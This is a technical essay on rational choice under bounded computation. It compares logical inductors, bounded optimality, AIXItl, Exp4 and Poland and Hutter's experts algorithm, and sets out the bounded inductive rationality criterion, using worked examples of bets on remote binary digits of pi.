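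Haim Gaifman, a logician, gave a formal account of credences under limited resources in 2004. His agent works with a finite set of sentences relevant to the question and the logical relations among them that it can derive with its resources. Its credences must be coherent over that small system, and they may have to change when it adds sentences or derives more relations. For the bet on pi, a system containing only "the digit is 0" and "the digit is 1" would be enough. Gaifman's account is more precise than Hacking's proposal about what the agent has worked out, but coherence over a small system also permits many different credences in the digit.

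### Prices that no fast trader can beat forever

Garrabrant and colleagues look for a stricter standard by changing who can make the Dutch book. De Finetti's bookmaker can use any logical fact, so only an omniscient agent is safe from him. Garrabrant and colleagues allow only bookmakers that are fast programs, and they ignore losses that stay below some finite limit.

The agent's credences are prices in a market that opens once a day, where a day is a stage in the computation. Each statement φ in some formal language has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the agent's credence in φ on that day, and the agent must buy and sell at that price. If Pₙ(φ) is 0.75, anyone may buy a share in φ from the agent, or sell one to it, for 75 cents.

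A deductive process slowly reveals which statements are provable. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of statements D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. For example, Dₙ might be the set of arithmetic theorems with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell. It can take into account all prices so far, including those of the current day, but the amounts it trades must depend continuously on the prices, so that a tiny change in price causes only a small change in the trade. The traders that matter are the efficiently computable ones. Here this means that the program writes down its strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by some polynomial in n. (Oesterheld and colleagues' notation, by contrast, fixes one bound g for the whole class.)

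Judging whether a trader beats the market requires a way to value shares in unsettled statements. A world assigns true or false to every statement. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". In each plausible world, a trader's holdings of cash and shares have a definite value. A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

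Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process produces the proof on day 20, the trader is never down more than $9.50 before then. From day 20 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is $10 ahead that day and gains another 50 cents each day after, which means it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from statements that are never settled. In another example from the paper, neither φ nor ψ is provable but "φ or ψ" is. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. A logical inductor differs from a panel of forecasters because a program can force the prices to be consistent with one another without knowing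 what the statements mean or having a view on whether they are true.

### Correcting a low price on digits of pi

In the earlier example, the bet in round n is on the binary digit of pi at position 2ⁿ. Let φₙ be the statement that this digit is 1, and suppose the market price of φₙ is 30 cents on day n, for every n. These prices satisfy Hacking's conditions if the price on a 0 is 70 cents. A trader adapted from one of Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs exploits these prices. It buys a full share in φₙ if the price is 40 cents or less and nothing if the price is 45 cents or more. Between those prices, the amount falls smoothly from one share to none, which keeps the strategy continuous.

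The digits at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Suppose for now that each digit is settled before the next day's trading. The trader loses 30 cents on every 0 and gains 70 cents on every 1, so its running total in dollars is −0.30, −0.60, −0.90, −0.20, −0.50, 0.20, −0.10, 0.60, 1.30 and 2.00. Ten digits are too few to prove much, and the exact half-and-half split is luck. But if half of the later digits are also 1s, the trader keeps gaining an average of 20 cents a share, so the market is not a logical inductor. To stop these gains, the price has to rise above 40 cents on all but finitely many days. A trader with a cut-off of 49 cents forces the price higher still, and opposite traders that sell shares when the price is above one half push it down, so the price can settle only at 50 cents.

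The trader in the proof also has to limit its risk. If it bought a share every day while the digits remained unsettled, its worst plausible losses would grow without limit, and it would not meet the definition of exploitation. So it never holds more than one unsettled share in total, and it buys again only after confirming that the last digit it bet on is settled.

This makes the trader extremely slow. Checking the digit at position 2ⁿ takes about 2ⁿ steps, as far as anyone knows. If the trader can do about n steps of checking on day n, it buys on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and then not until day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose such traders to make the proof easier and that cleverer ones would profit sooner. A trader could, for instance, spread its budget over many small purchases. But no trader could learn much faster than its results come in. Even with n³ steps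 available on day n, a trader can check digits only up to about position 10¹⁸ by day one million, which covers roughly the first 60 digits in the series.

### Setting the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market satisfying the definition of a logical inductor exists for every deductive process. They give an algorithm that constructs one by balancing all the traders' bets against one another.

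The algorithm first lists the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial. On day n, it runs each program for no more steps than its polynomial allows. A program that hasn't produced a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader is on the list.

Next, the algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's trades whenever they could take its losses past its budget in some plausible world. It then combines all the copies into one trader. The kth trader on the list joins on day k, and its copy with a budget of b dollars has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so the third trader's copy with a $2 budget has weight 1/32. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2.

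The algorithm only has to prevent the combined trader from exploiting the market, because if any single trader exploits it, the combined trader does too. Some copy of the successful trader has a budget large enough never to run out. The combined trader receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and loses at most $2 on everything else.

It does this by choosing prices after reading the combined trader's strategy for the day. In an example with just two traders, one acts as if φₙ were worth 30 cents and buys 9 × (0.3 − price) shares, where a negative number means selling. The other acts as if φₙ were worth 50 cents and buys 1 × (0.5 − price) shares. At a price of 32 cents, the first sells 0.18 shares and the second buys 0.18 shares. The combined trader therefore makes no trade and cannot gain, whatever the digit turns out to be.

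The second trader gains at the expense of the first. Over the ten digits above, the second trader buys 1.8 shares for 57.6 cents and receives 90 cents, a profit of 32.4 cents. If half of the later digits are 1s and the first trader has $1 to lose, it will be nearly out of money after about 31 days. The algorithm then cuts back the first trader's trades, and the price rises from 32 cents to 50. Copies of the first trader with bigger budgets last longer, but they carry less weight.

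With many statements and traders, it is less obvious that suitable prices exist. The proof uses a rule for adjusting prices. The rule adds to each statement's price the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at the current prices, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. If the combined trader deals in m statements, a list of their prices is a point in an m-dimensional cube. The rule maps each point of the cube to a point of the cube, and the map is continuous because the traders' strategies are continuous. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule therefore leaves at least one point unchanged.

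At that fixed point, the combined trader cannot profit from any statement. If it buys shares in φ, the price must already be $1, because otherwise the rule would raise it, and a share bought for $1 cannot gain value. If it sells, the price must already be $0, and selling for nothing cannot make a profit.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the fixed point exists but doesn't show how to find it. Applying the rule repeatedly can fail even with the two traders above. Starting from 30 cents, the price moves to 50 cents, then to 0, and then alternates between $1 and 0 forever, although a price of 32 cents would not have changed. The algorithm instead tries all possible lists of fractional prices one by one until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Such a list must exist near the fixed point. Over all days, the gains add up to at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …,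 which is $1. The combined trader therefore never exploits the market, and neither do any of the traders it combines.

The definition requires continuous strategies because of statements that refer to their own prices, such as one that is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell at any other price, it would trade at every price. A continuous trader's order changes without jumps as the price changes, so somewhere between buying and selling there is a price at which it does neither, and the algorithm can set that price.

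### What a logical inductor learns

Two theorems cover the cases that matter most for the bet on pi. The theorem on provable sequences, which Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction, concerns any series of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write down in polynomial time. It guarantees that

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows,

however long the proofs are. If the statements are all refutable, the prices tend to 0.

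For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each input n, running the program would prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2, but the run may not finish until long after day n. The statements are easy to write down, so the theorem applies, and from some day on the market prices each of them close to $1 well before the run finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

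A related theorem covers statements of which exactly one is true, such as "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2". The sum of their prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if nothing indicates which one is true. Hacking's conditions placed only one constraint on the digit, that the credences in 0 and 1 sum to 1, and a logical inductor also satisfies it in the long run.

Provability induction can't price the digits themselves, because some of the statements φₙ are true and others false, and nobody knows a fast way of telling which. The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies deals with them. Take any rule that gives each day a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to infinity. The rule might pick every third day, or every day on which the price is above one half. It has to run in polynomial time, but it may use the market's prices, and its weights must depend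 on them continuously. (The second rule would therefore need a gradual cut-off.) Let vₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The series is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such rule,

(w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

This means no such rule can single out days on which the statements are true more or less often than usual. If the series is pseudorandom in this sense and each statement is provable or refutable, then Pₙ(φₙ) → p. The value of p would be one half for binary digits and one tenth for the statement that a decimal digit is 7.

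The proof uses the trader from the digit example, with p in place of one half. If the price stays more than ε below p on infinitely many days, the trader buys on those days. Its purchases follow one of the permitted rules, so a fraction p of its shares must pay out in the long run, while it pays noticeably less than p for each. Once it has bought a large number S of shares, its worst plausible position is at least (ε/4)S − 1, where the 1 allows for the unsettled share being worthless. This bound grows without limit, which contradicts the assumption that the market is a logical inductor. Provability induction is the special case p = 1, since every statement selected from a series of theorems is true.

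A logical inductor ends up with a credence of one half, as Savage's person and common sense would, without anyone building that value in. This result depends on the digits being pseudorandom, which nobody has proved. The condition is also strict, because the rules may use the prices of a market that itself runs for much longer than polynomial time. Digits at positions 2ⁿ might not be far enough out, and Garrabrant and colleagues use positions that grow far faster.

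If the digits had a pattern that a fast rule could detect, the prices would adapt to it. Suppose such a rule picked out days on which 60 per cent of the digits were 1s. By another of the paper's theorems, if the average gap between price and truth on those days converges, it converges to zero. The agent should then take the bet on the days the rule picks whenever the safe option pays less than 0.6.

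Good credences can look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a series of statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one remote digit of pi determines whether the statements in a block are all true or all false. An agent that can't predict the digits should give every statement a credence of one half. Yet at the end of a large block of truths, nearly all the statements so far have been true, and a later block of falsehoods may reverse this. The overall frequency of truths never converges, so the theorem doesn't apply. A stronger version does, because it covers only rules that pick new statements slowly enough for the earlier ones to be settled, and it gives the expected credence of one half.

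### What the guarantees leave out

These theorems only give guarantees in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can change a logical inductor's prices in any way on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. On day 333 of the series above, when the position first passes 10¹⁰⁰, the market could therefore price the digit at 99 cents without violating any theorem about logical inductors. An agent that faced the bet only on that day and followed the price would turn down the safe 0.6.

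There is no general way to find out when the prices become reliable. For each provable statement, the price eventually stays within any chosen distance of $1, but Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program can compute, for every such statement, a day from which the price stays that close. Anyone with such a program could use it to decide which statements are provable, and this is known to be impossible for theories strong enough to describe computations.

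The algorithm is also far too slow to run. To test one list of prices for m statements, it checks the combined trader's gains under every way of making those statements true or false, which is 2ᵐ cases in a direct search. With 100 statements on day 100, that is about 10³⁰ cases for each list it tries. Extracting the digit at position 2¹⁰⁰ takes about as many steps as testing a single list. Logical inductors outpace deduction when time is counted in days, but the computing within each day may exceed what it would take to settle the question directly.

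Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method for predicting sequences, which no computer can carry out but which has influenced practical methods that combine many predictors. They list 17 properties that people have wanted from reasoning about unproved statements and claim to achieve the first 12, all of which follow from computability and the condition on traders. The properties they do not achieve include running efficiently and being able to focus on the claims that matter for a decision, thinking about them only for as long as the decision requires. They trace the second of these to Savage's 1967 paper.

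That last omission is serious for the bet on pi. In the earlier choice between a safe $60 and a $100 bet on the millionth binary digit, a few seconds of computing were worth $20 to the agent, but a logical inductor has no step that calculates this value. Its prices change as the deductive process and the traders work through their own lists, in an order unrelated to the agent's decisions.

An agent could still use a price to maximize expected utility. If the price of a remote digit is close to 50 cents, the bet is worth about 0.5 and the agent correctly takes the safe 0.6. But the closer the options are in value, the more accurate the price has to be. If the safe option pays 0.51, a price of 52 cents leads to the wrong choice, and the agent can't know how many more days the error will take to shrink below a cent. Limiting the traders' gains also doesn't limit the agent's losses, because a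 trader buys about one share at a time, while the agent may face a bet worth a million times as much on one of the days when the price is badly off.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, start from the decision instead. They describe a person's state of mind with a family of credence functions, each of which applies under particular choice conditions. As the person's attention shifts, further batches of obvious logical facts become available, and the person maximizes expected utility with the function that applies. This connects credences to actions without requiring logical omniscience. However, coherence within each function doesn't determine a credence for a remote digit, since the digit is not among the obvious facts. That credence would have to come from another source, such as a logical inductor.

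Combining the two would leave a further difficulty. The market settles every share according to whether a statement is true, whatever the agent chooses, but a decision usually reveals the payoff of only one option. Sometimes the payoff also depends on the choice itself, and then agents that maximize a logical inductor's expectations can go wrong. The logical induction criterion limits what traders can earn from the agent's prices, but it doesn't constrain which option the agent takes or how much reward it receives.

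## Measuring an agent against a class of bounded programs

A theory can evaluate an agent by comparing its reward with what other programs would earn under a limit on time or memory, instead of requiring the best action in each decision. How demanding this standard is depends on which programs are included and how much more computing the agent may use than they do.

### The best program for a given machine

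Russell and Subramanian compare programs that run on the same machine. Their definition starts from a machine M, a set of environments with a probability for each, and a utility function that scores everything that happens to the agent. The value V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M in the environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = the l that maximizes V(l, M, E) among all programs that M can run.

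Perfect rationality maximizes over every way of responding to observations, including ways that no program on machine M could carry out in time. In tournament chess, a program could in principle find the best move by searching every line to the end of the game, but its clock would run out first, and bounded optimality counts that as a loss. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, and at least one of them has the highest expected score, so some program is always bounded optimal.

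Russell and Subramanian construct the best program for simple agents that choose among ready-made procedures. Each procedure has a known running time and a known quality, which is the expected reward from acting on its output. For a bet on an early digit of pi, playing safe might take no time and have quality 0.6. The program that guesses with 70 per cent accuracy might take 2 seconds and have quality 0.65, and computing the digit might take 7 seconds and have quality 0.8. With a fixed deadline, the agent should run the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time, which is the guesser if the deadline is 5 seconds. If each second instead reduces the reward by c, the agent should run the procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time. When c is 0.02, the three procedures score 0.60, 0.61 and 0.66, so the agent should compute the digit. When c is 0.03, they score 0.60,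 0.59 and 0.59, so it should play safe.

An agent that doesn't know its deadline may do better to run several procedures in turn and act on the best result so far. In Russell and Subramanian's example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in a 10-second period. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is better than the 7-second procedure alone, which gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, but no better than the 5-second procedure alone, which also gives 0.25. Sequences did have an advantage in their simulated mail sorter, which had to read each postcode before the next letter arrived. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

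The exact optimum depends on small details of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard that ignores constant factors. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l gets on M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀,

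where kM is the same machine running k times as fast. In other words, a fixed hardware upgrade would bring the program level with any rival in all sufficiently complex environments.

Under the looser standard, a single program can handle any deadline. It runs the best procedure for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. If a program designed for the actual deadline needs t seconds, the first deadline in the series that allows t seconds is less than 2t. The earlier runs add up to less than another 2t, so a machine four times as fast finishes all the runs within t seconds. In the three-procedure example, this program is worth about 0.55 on the faster machine, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original one. Most of the gain comes from the hardware, since the best program for the faster machine would be worth about 0.58.

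The weakness of bounded optimality is that someone has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian show that a designer can learn the program's procedures and their qualities from examples. If each learned procedure is within 0.01 of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is also within 0.01, the finished program is within 0.03 of the optimum. But they acknowledge that they studied only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for larger sets of programs.

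As in the prime game, the best program may be one that just outputs the right answers. If the machine will face only 10,000 bets on pi, at positions fixed in advance, that program is a table of answers. The table would fit in 8 megabytes, but nobody can write it down. The designer can rule it out by spreading the environments over far more positions than the memory can hold. But the designer must still estimate how well each remaining program would do on digits that nobody has computed, which requires credences that logical omniscience forbids.

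### Programs that have to prove their claims

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has the agent do the searching. He introduced the idea in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000 and developed it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He starts with an ideal agent called AIXI, which initially knows nothing about its environment. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives a program of b bits the weight 2⁻ᵇ, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. No computer can do this calculation, so Hutter also describes AIXItl, a computable version that is measured only against programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per round.

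Each competing program outputs an action and a number, which is the future reward it claims its own policy will earn. If the agent simply followed the highest claim, a program could win every round by exaggerating. AIXItl therefore admits only programs for which it has a proof that the claim never exceeds the policy's true expected reward under AIXI's weights. It works as follows:

1. Before the first round, write out every string of a chosen length P and check whether it is a proof that some program never overclaims. Keep the programs that have such a proof and are at most l bits long.
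2. In each round, run all of these programs for up to t steps. If one fails to finish, set its claim to zero.
3. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, observe the result, and return to step 2.

By construction, AIXItl's claim in every round is at least as high as that of any program that is short and fast enough and has a short enough proof. Since no claim overstates the expected reward, a high claim guarantees a high expected reward.

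Each round takes on the order of 2ˡ × t steps. With l = 100, only enough for about a dozen characters of text, the agent may have to run 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs per round. A machine that finished 10¹⁸ of them every second would need 40,000 years for each decision. The preparation takes about P² × 2ᴾ steps, and the proofs are typically much longer than the programs. For proofs of 1,000 bits, the preparation takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps. Hutter says a direct implementation is possible for toy problems at best.

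Requiring proof also excludes some programs that act well. A program's claims may be accurate even though no proof of this exists, or the shortest proof is longer than P. Another program may find good actions quickly but take far too long to justify claiming a high reward for them. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, good actions ever arise without some justification, but he concedes that this justification may not yield a provable estimate of reward.

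This is a serious problem for bets on pi. Suppose the safe option gives a reward of only 0.4, so betting on remote digits is better as long as about half of them are 1s. AIXI's weights ignore running time, so once the agent has seen enough digits to identify the rule behind them, the expected reward of a bet under these weights is close to 1 if the digit is 1 and close to 0 if it is 0. A program that always bets and claims 0.49 doesn't overclaim on average, but it does whenever the digit is 0, so AIXItl has to reject it. To make an acceptable claim above 0.4, a program would have to establish that this particular digit is 1. If no program can do that within t steps, AIXItl will probably keep taking the 0.4. Looking many rounds ahead wouldn't help, since nobody has proved that half of the digits are 1s. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by testing promises against experience instead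 of requiring proof.

### Regret against a list of experts

Another approach requires only that the agent do nearly as well as the best program on a list. The usual measure is regret, the reward that the best hypothesis on the list would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. It comes from research on multi-armed bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, like a gambler choosing among slot machines, and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. In the version with expert advice, N hypotheses, called experts, each recommend an option before every round but make no promises.

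The standard algorithm is Exp4, short for "exponential weights algorithm for exploration and exploitation with experts", for which Peter Auer and colleagues proved a bound in 2002. It starts by giving every hypothesis a weight of 1. In each round, it chooses an option at random, with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by the hypotheses that recommend it. It then observes the loss, which is 1 minus the reward, and uses it to estimate each hypothesis's loss. *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (2023) gives this estimate as the observed loss divided by the probability of choosing that option if the hypothesis recommended it, and zero otherwise. Exp4 then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by e^(−η × estimated loss), where η is a small number called the learning rate.

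Dividing the observed loss by the probability of the choice corrects for the agent seeing only the loss of the option it chose. Suppose the hypotheses that recommend betting on the digit hold a fifth of the weight, and the bet would lose 1. Exp4 bets with probability 0.2. If it bets, it records a loss of 1/0.2 = 5 for betting, and otherwise it records zero. The average recorded loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which equals the true loss.

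For K options, N hypotheses and T rounds, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) sets η to √(2 ln N / (TK)). The expected regret is then at most

√(2TK ln N).

With two options, 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.026, so an estimated loss of 5 reduces a hypothesis's weight by about 12 per cent. The bound is 526, or 0.053 per round. If one hypothesis always takes the safe 0.6, it earns 6,000 in total, so Exp4's expected total is at least 5,474. This is more than the roughly 5,000 from betting every time, and the guarantee requires no assumption about the digits.

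The number of hypotheses matters so little because each observation gives the agent information about every hypothesis that recommended the chosen option. If the agent treated the 1,000 hypotheses as separate slot machines, N would replace K in the formula and the bound would be 11,754, which is uninformative because the agent can win at most 10,000. Under Exp4, increasing the number of hypotheses from 1,000 to a million raises the bound only from 526 to 743, but the agent has to run all of them in every round, which takes a thousand times as much computing.

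Other published proofs have larger constants. For the same numbers, *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) gives a bound of about 980, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives about 1,290. But no algorithm can improve on Exp4 by much more than a constant factor here. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024) proves that, when there are more hypotheses than options, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order √(TK ln(N/K)). Exp4's bound has ln N in place of ln(N/K), but the two are close in this example, at 6.9 and 6.2.

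These bounds apply to regret averaged over the agent's own random choices, so the regret in a single run can exceed them. The variant in *Explore no more* (2015) guarantees that, with 99 per cent probability, a single run's regret in this example stays below about 1,460.

### Competing with every program

Exp4's bound is useless for an infinite list, because ln N is then infinite. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) extends the approach to all programs. A program of b bits gets the weight w = 2⁻ᵇ and joins only in round (1/w)⁸, so the agent considers only finitely many programs in any round.

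In round t, the agent explores with probability t^(−1/4), which means that it follows a program drawn at random according to the weights and updates that program's estimated loss. Otherwise it follows the program with the lowest score, which is its estimated past loss, scaled by a learning rate, plus a penalty for length and minus a random bonus. The regret against a program of weight w is at most a constant times

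(1/w)¹¹ + ln(1/w) × T^(7/8) × √(ln T).

This tends to zero when divided by T, so in the long run the agent's average reward is at least as good as any single program's. Poland and Hutter suggest making the agent fully computable by stopping each program after a number of steps that grows with t, such as 2ᵗ.

Reaching the long run takes an extremely large number of rounds. A program of just 10 bits joins in round 2⁸⁰, about 10²⁴. For a strategy of 500 bits, which Poland and Hutter regard as suited to a moderately complex task, the first term of the bound is 2⁵⁵⁰⁰. They accept that the bounds seem irrelevant in practice except for small classes. They also expect the algorithm to learn slowly because it guards too much against the worst case. In round 10,000 it still explores a tenth of the time, even if it has already identified the bad programs.

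Poland and Hutter also deal with the problem that regret can fail to count a choice's effect on later rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for a player whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the agent plays repeatedly against an opponent that cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. Always cooperating is better over time, but an algorithm that compares losses one round at a time will learn to defect. Poland and Hutter therefore leave each chosen program in control for a period that lengthens slowly over successive choices, so that its score includes its later effects. At the rate they use in their proof, the period reaches two rounds at the 65,536th choice and three at about the 43 millionth.

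Longer periods don't help with irreversible mistakes. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, one program always prays and another always curses, and a single curse sends the agent to hell permanently. An agent that explores will eventually curse. Its regret can still be low, because they measure regret along the history that actually occurred, in which the praying program is in hell too.

### What each comparison assumes

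| Approach | Rewards of untaken options | Randomization | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimality | The designer's model has to supply them | Not needed | The machine, the utility function and the probability of each environment |
| AIXItl | The agent estimates them with AIXI's weights | Not needed | A system for checking proofs, and limits on program and proof length |
| Exp4 | They must have definite values, which the agent need not see | Needed | The list of hypotheses, the range of rewards and the number of rounds |
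| Poland and Hutter | As for Exp4 | Needed | A weight for each program and a limit on losses, but not the number of rounds |

Exp4 needs to randomize because its guarantee covers adversarial environments. Suppose an environment with two options can predict a deterministic agent and always puts a reward of 1 on the option the agent will not choose. After 10,000 rounds the agent has earned nothing, while one of the options has offered at least 5,000, so the agent's regret against the two constant hypotheses is at least 5,000. Exp4's bound holds if the agent randomizes and the environment has to set the rewards before the draw.

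Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents can almost always randomize in practice. They still object to building randomization into a definition of rationality, because a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the decisions an agent faces. They also define a reward only for the option the agent takes. This makes little difference for a digit of pi, since betting on the digit doesn't change it. It matters when the rewards themselves depend on the agent's choice, because an agent can then have low regret and still get low reward.

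### How the choice of class decides the verdict

Suppose that half of the digits in 10,000 bets on pi are 1s. An agent that always takes the safe 0.6 earns 6,000. If the class contains only "always bet" and "always play safe", the agent's regret is zero. Adding the program that guesses with 70 per cent accuracy raises the best total to 6,500 and the regret to 500. Adding a program that computes every digit raises the best total to 8,000 and the regret to 2,000. The agent's choices and reward are the same in all three cases.

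An agent can also have no regret and still perform poorly if the class lacks good hypotheses. If "always bet" is the only hypothesis, an agent that always bets has no regret, although it gives up about 1,000 by ignoring the safe option. Regret compares the agent only with hypotheses in the class, so it does not measure the loss from leaving out a better one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the class contain every hypothesis the agent is willing to consider, much as a Bayesian agent's prior covers every possibility it takes seriously. This still allows an agent to consider very few hypotheses.

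Making the class as large as possible does not solve the problem, because Exp4's bound grows with the number of programs. The class of all programs of slightly more than 10,000 bits includes one that lists the right answer to each of the 10,000 bets. But it contains at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs, so ln N is at least 6,931 and the bound is over 16,600, more than the agent could possibly lose. With two options and all programs of b bits, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after about 277 rounds per bit. That is 27,700 rounds for 100-bit programs and about 19 billion for programs that fill 8 megabytes.

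A time limit doesn't exclude such lists, just as discounting didn't exclude Bob's table of factors. But any finite list runs out over an endless series of bets, so a program that keeps predicting correctly has to compute the digits or find a pattern in them. This is one reason standards based on time limits usually concern long-run performance and constrain any particular bet very little.

A larger class also requires more computing from the agent. A bounded-optimal program belongs to the class, so it needs no more computing than the other programs in it. AIXItl may need 2ˡ times as much as any one program in its class, and Exp4 needs about N times as much. Hutter wanted an agent that runs in time t and does at least as well as every program that runs in time t, but he thinks that none may exist.

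One can subtract a penalty for computation from each program's reward, but Exp4 still has to run even the most computationally demanding programs in every round to find out what they recommend, and its regret does not include that computation.

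## Bounded inductive rationality: the criterion

Oesterheld and colleagues replace regret with a criterion that uses only the rewards the agent received. An agent that meets it is a bounded inductive agent, which they call a "boundedly rational inductive agent" (BRIA). The agent forecasts its own reward in every round and must not be too optimistic on average. If a hypothesis predicts a higher reward than the agent does, the agent may continue to disbelieve it only if the rewards keep falling short of that prediction when the agent tries the hypothesis.

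### One decision after another

In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The next set of options may depend on its earlier choices. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld compares this to someone putting five boxes on a table every day. The agent picks one box, gets its contents, and never sees what was in the other four.

The criterion judges each choice by the reward in its own round. Oesterheld gives the example of a blue box that has a high immediate reward but lowers the rewards for the next 1,000 rounds. By this criterion, the agent should still take it. If a task comes in separate episodes, he suggests treating each episode as a single decision whose options are whole plans.

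Tasks that never reset are harder. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* describes a problem that can arise when hypotheses buy the right to a later reward. Suppose a plan pays 15 on day three if a fair coin lands heads on day two, and 5 if it lands tails. On day one, the right to its reward is worth 10. Suppose also that the hypothesis that buys this right must sell it to any other hypothesis that offers more than it paid. After heads, a rival offers slightly over 10. After tails, no rival makes an offer. The first hypothesis ends up with about 10 or 5, an average of 7.5, so it would lose money on average by paying 10 for the best plan. The agent may then choose a worse plan.

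Bets on pi avoid this problem because each one pays out in its own round. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, round t offers a choice between a reward equal to the binary digit of pi at position 2ᵗ and a safe option worth xₜ. Suppose xₜ is 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.7 in even rounds, and half of the digits in each kind of round are 1s, with no pattern that the agent can detect. Always taking the safe option averages 0.5, and so does always taking the digit. The right policy is to take the digit in odd rounds and the safe option in even rounds, which averages (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6. The reverse averages 0.4.

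### No correct odds for a single bet

Earnings may take many rounds to approach these averages. Five of the first ten digits in the series are 1s, but only one of the five falls in an odd round. As a result, the policies' earnings over those ten rounds are in the reverse of their long-run order. The right policy earns 4.5, always taking the safe option or always taking the digit earns 5, and doing the opposite of the right policy earns 5.5.

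A theory that gave the right odds for each bet from the start would avoid such accidents, but Oesterheld and colleagues think that none can exist. They also don't expect a theory to specify the best use of ten hours on a particular computer. They give little argument for either claim, but the failures of earlier attempts support them. The best program for a single bet is one that already contains the answer, and consistency alone does not determine the credence. Nobody has found another standard that works, though these failures don't prove that every other standard would fail.

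Oesterheld and colleagues therefore require only that the agent learn to choose well in the limit. If remote digits are unpredictable, the agent must eventually treat them as even bets, but not necessarily from the start.

This makes the criterion very permissive about any particular round. An agent that meets it would still meet it if we changed the agent's choices and forecasts in the first million rounds and left all later rounds the same. Logical inductors have the same weakness. Neither theory can guide someone who faces a single bet on a remote digit unless they have reason to think the learning has already happened.

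### Estimates, promises and records

In every round the agent makes a choice and estimates the reward from that choice. The choice corresponds to a hypothesis's recommendation, and the estimate corresponds to its promise.

The agent rejects a hypothesis in a given round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate. "Rejects" is slightly misleading, because the agent rejects the promise but may still do what the hypothesis recommends.

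A test set for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent chose the option it recommends. The agent doesn't have to include every such round. If it picked the test rounds after seeing the rewards, it could list only the rounds in which the digit was 0 and make any hypothesis that bets on digits look bad. Oesterheld and colleagues treat the list of hypotheses under test as part of what the agent computes in each round, so a test counts whether it turns out well or badly.

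The record of a hypothesis is the sum, over its test rounds so far, of the reward received minus the reward promised:

record after round T = Σ (rₜ − pₜ), summed over test rounds t ≤ T,

where rₜ is the reward and pₜ the promise. A hypothesis that delivers exactly what it promises has a record of zero, and one that promises too much has a negative record.

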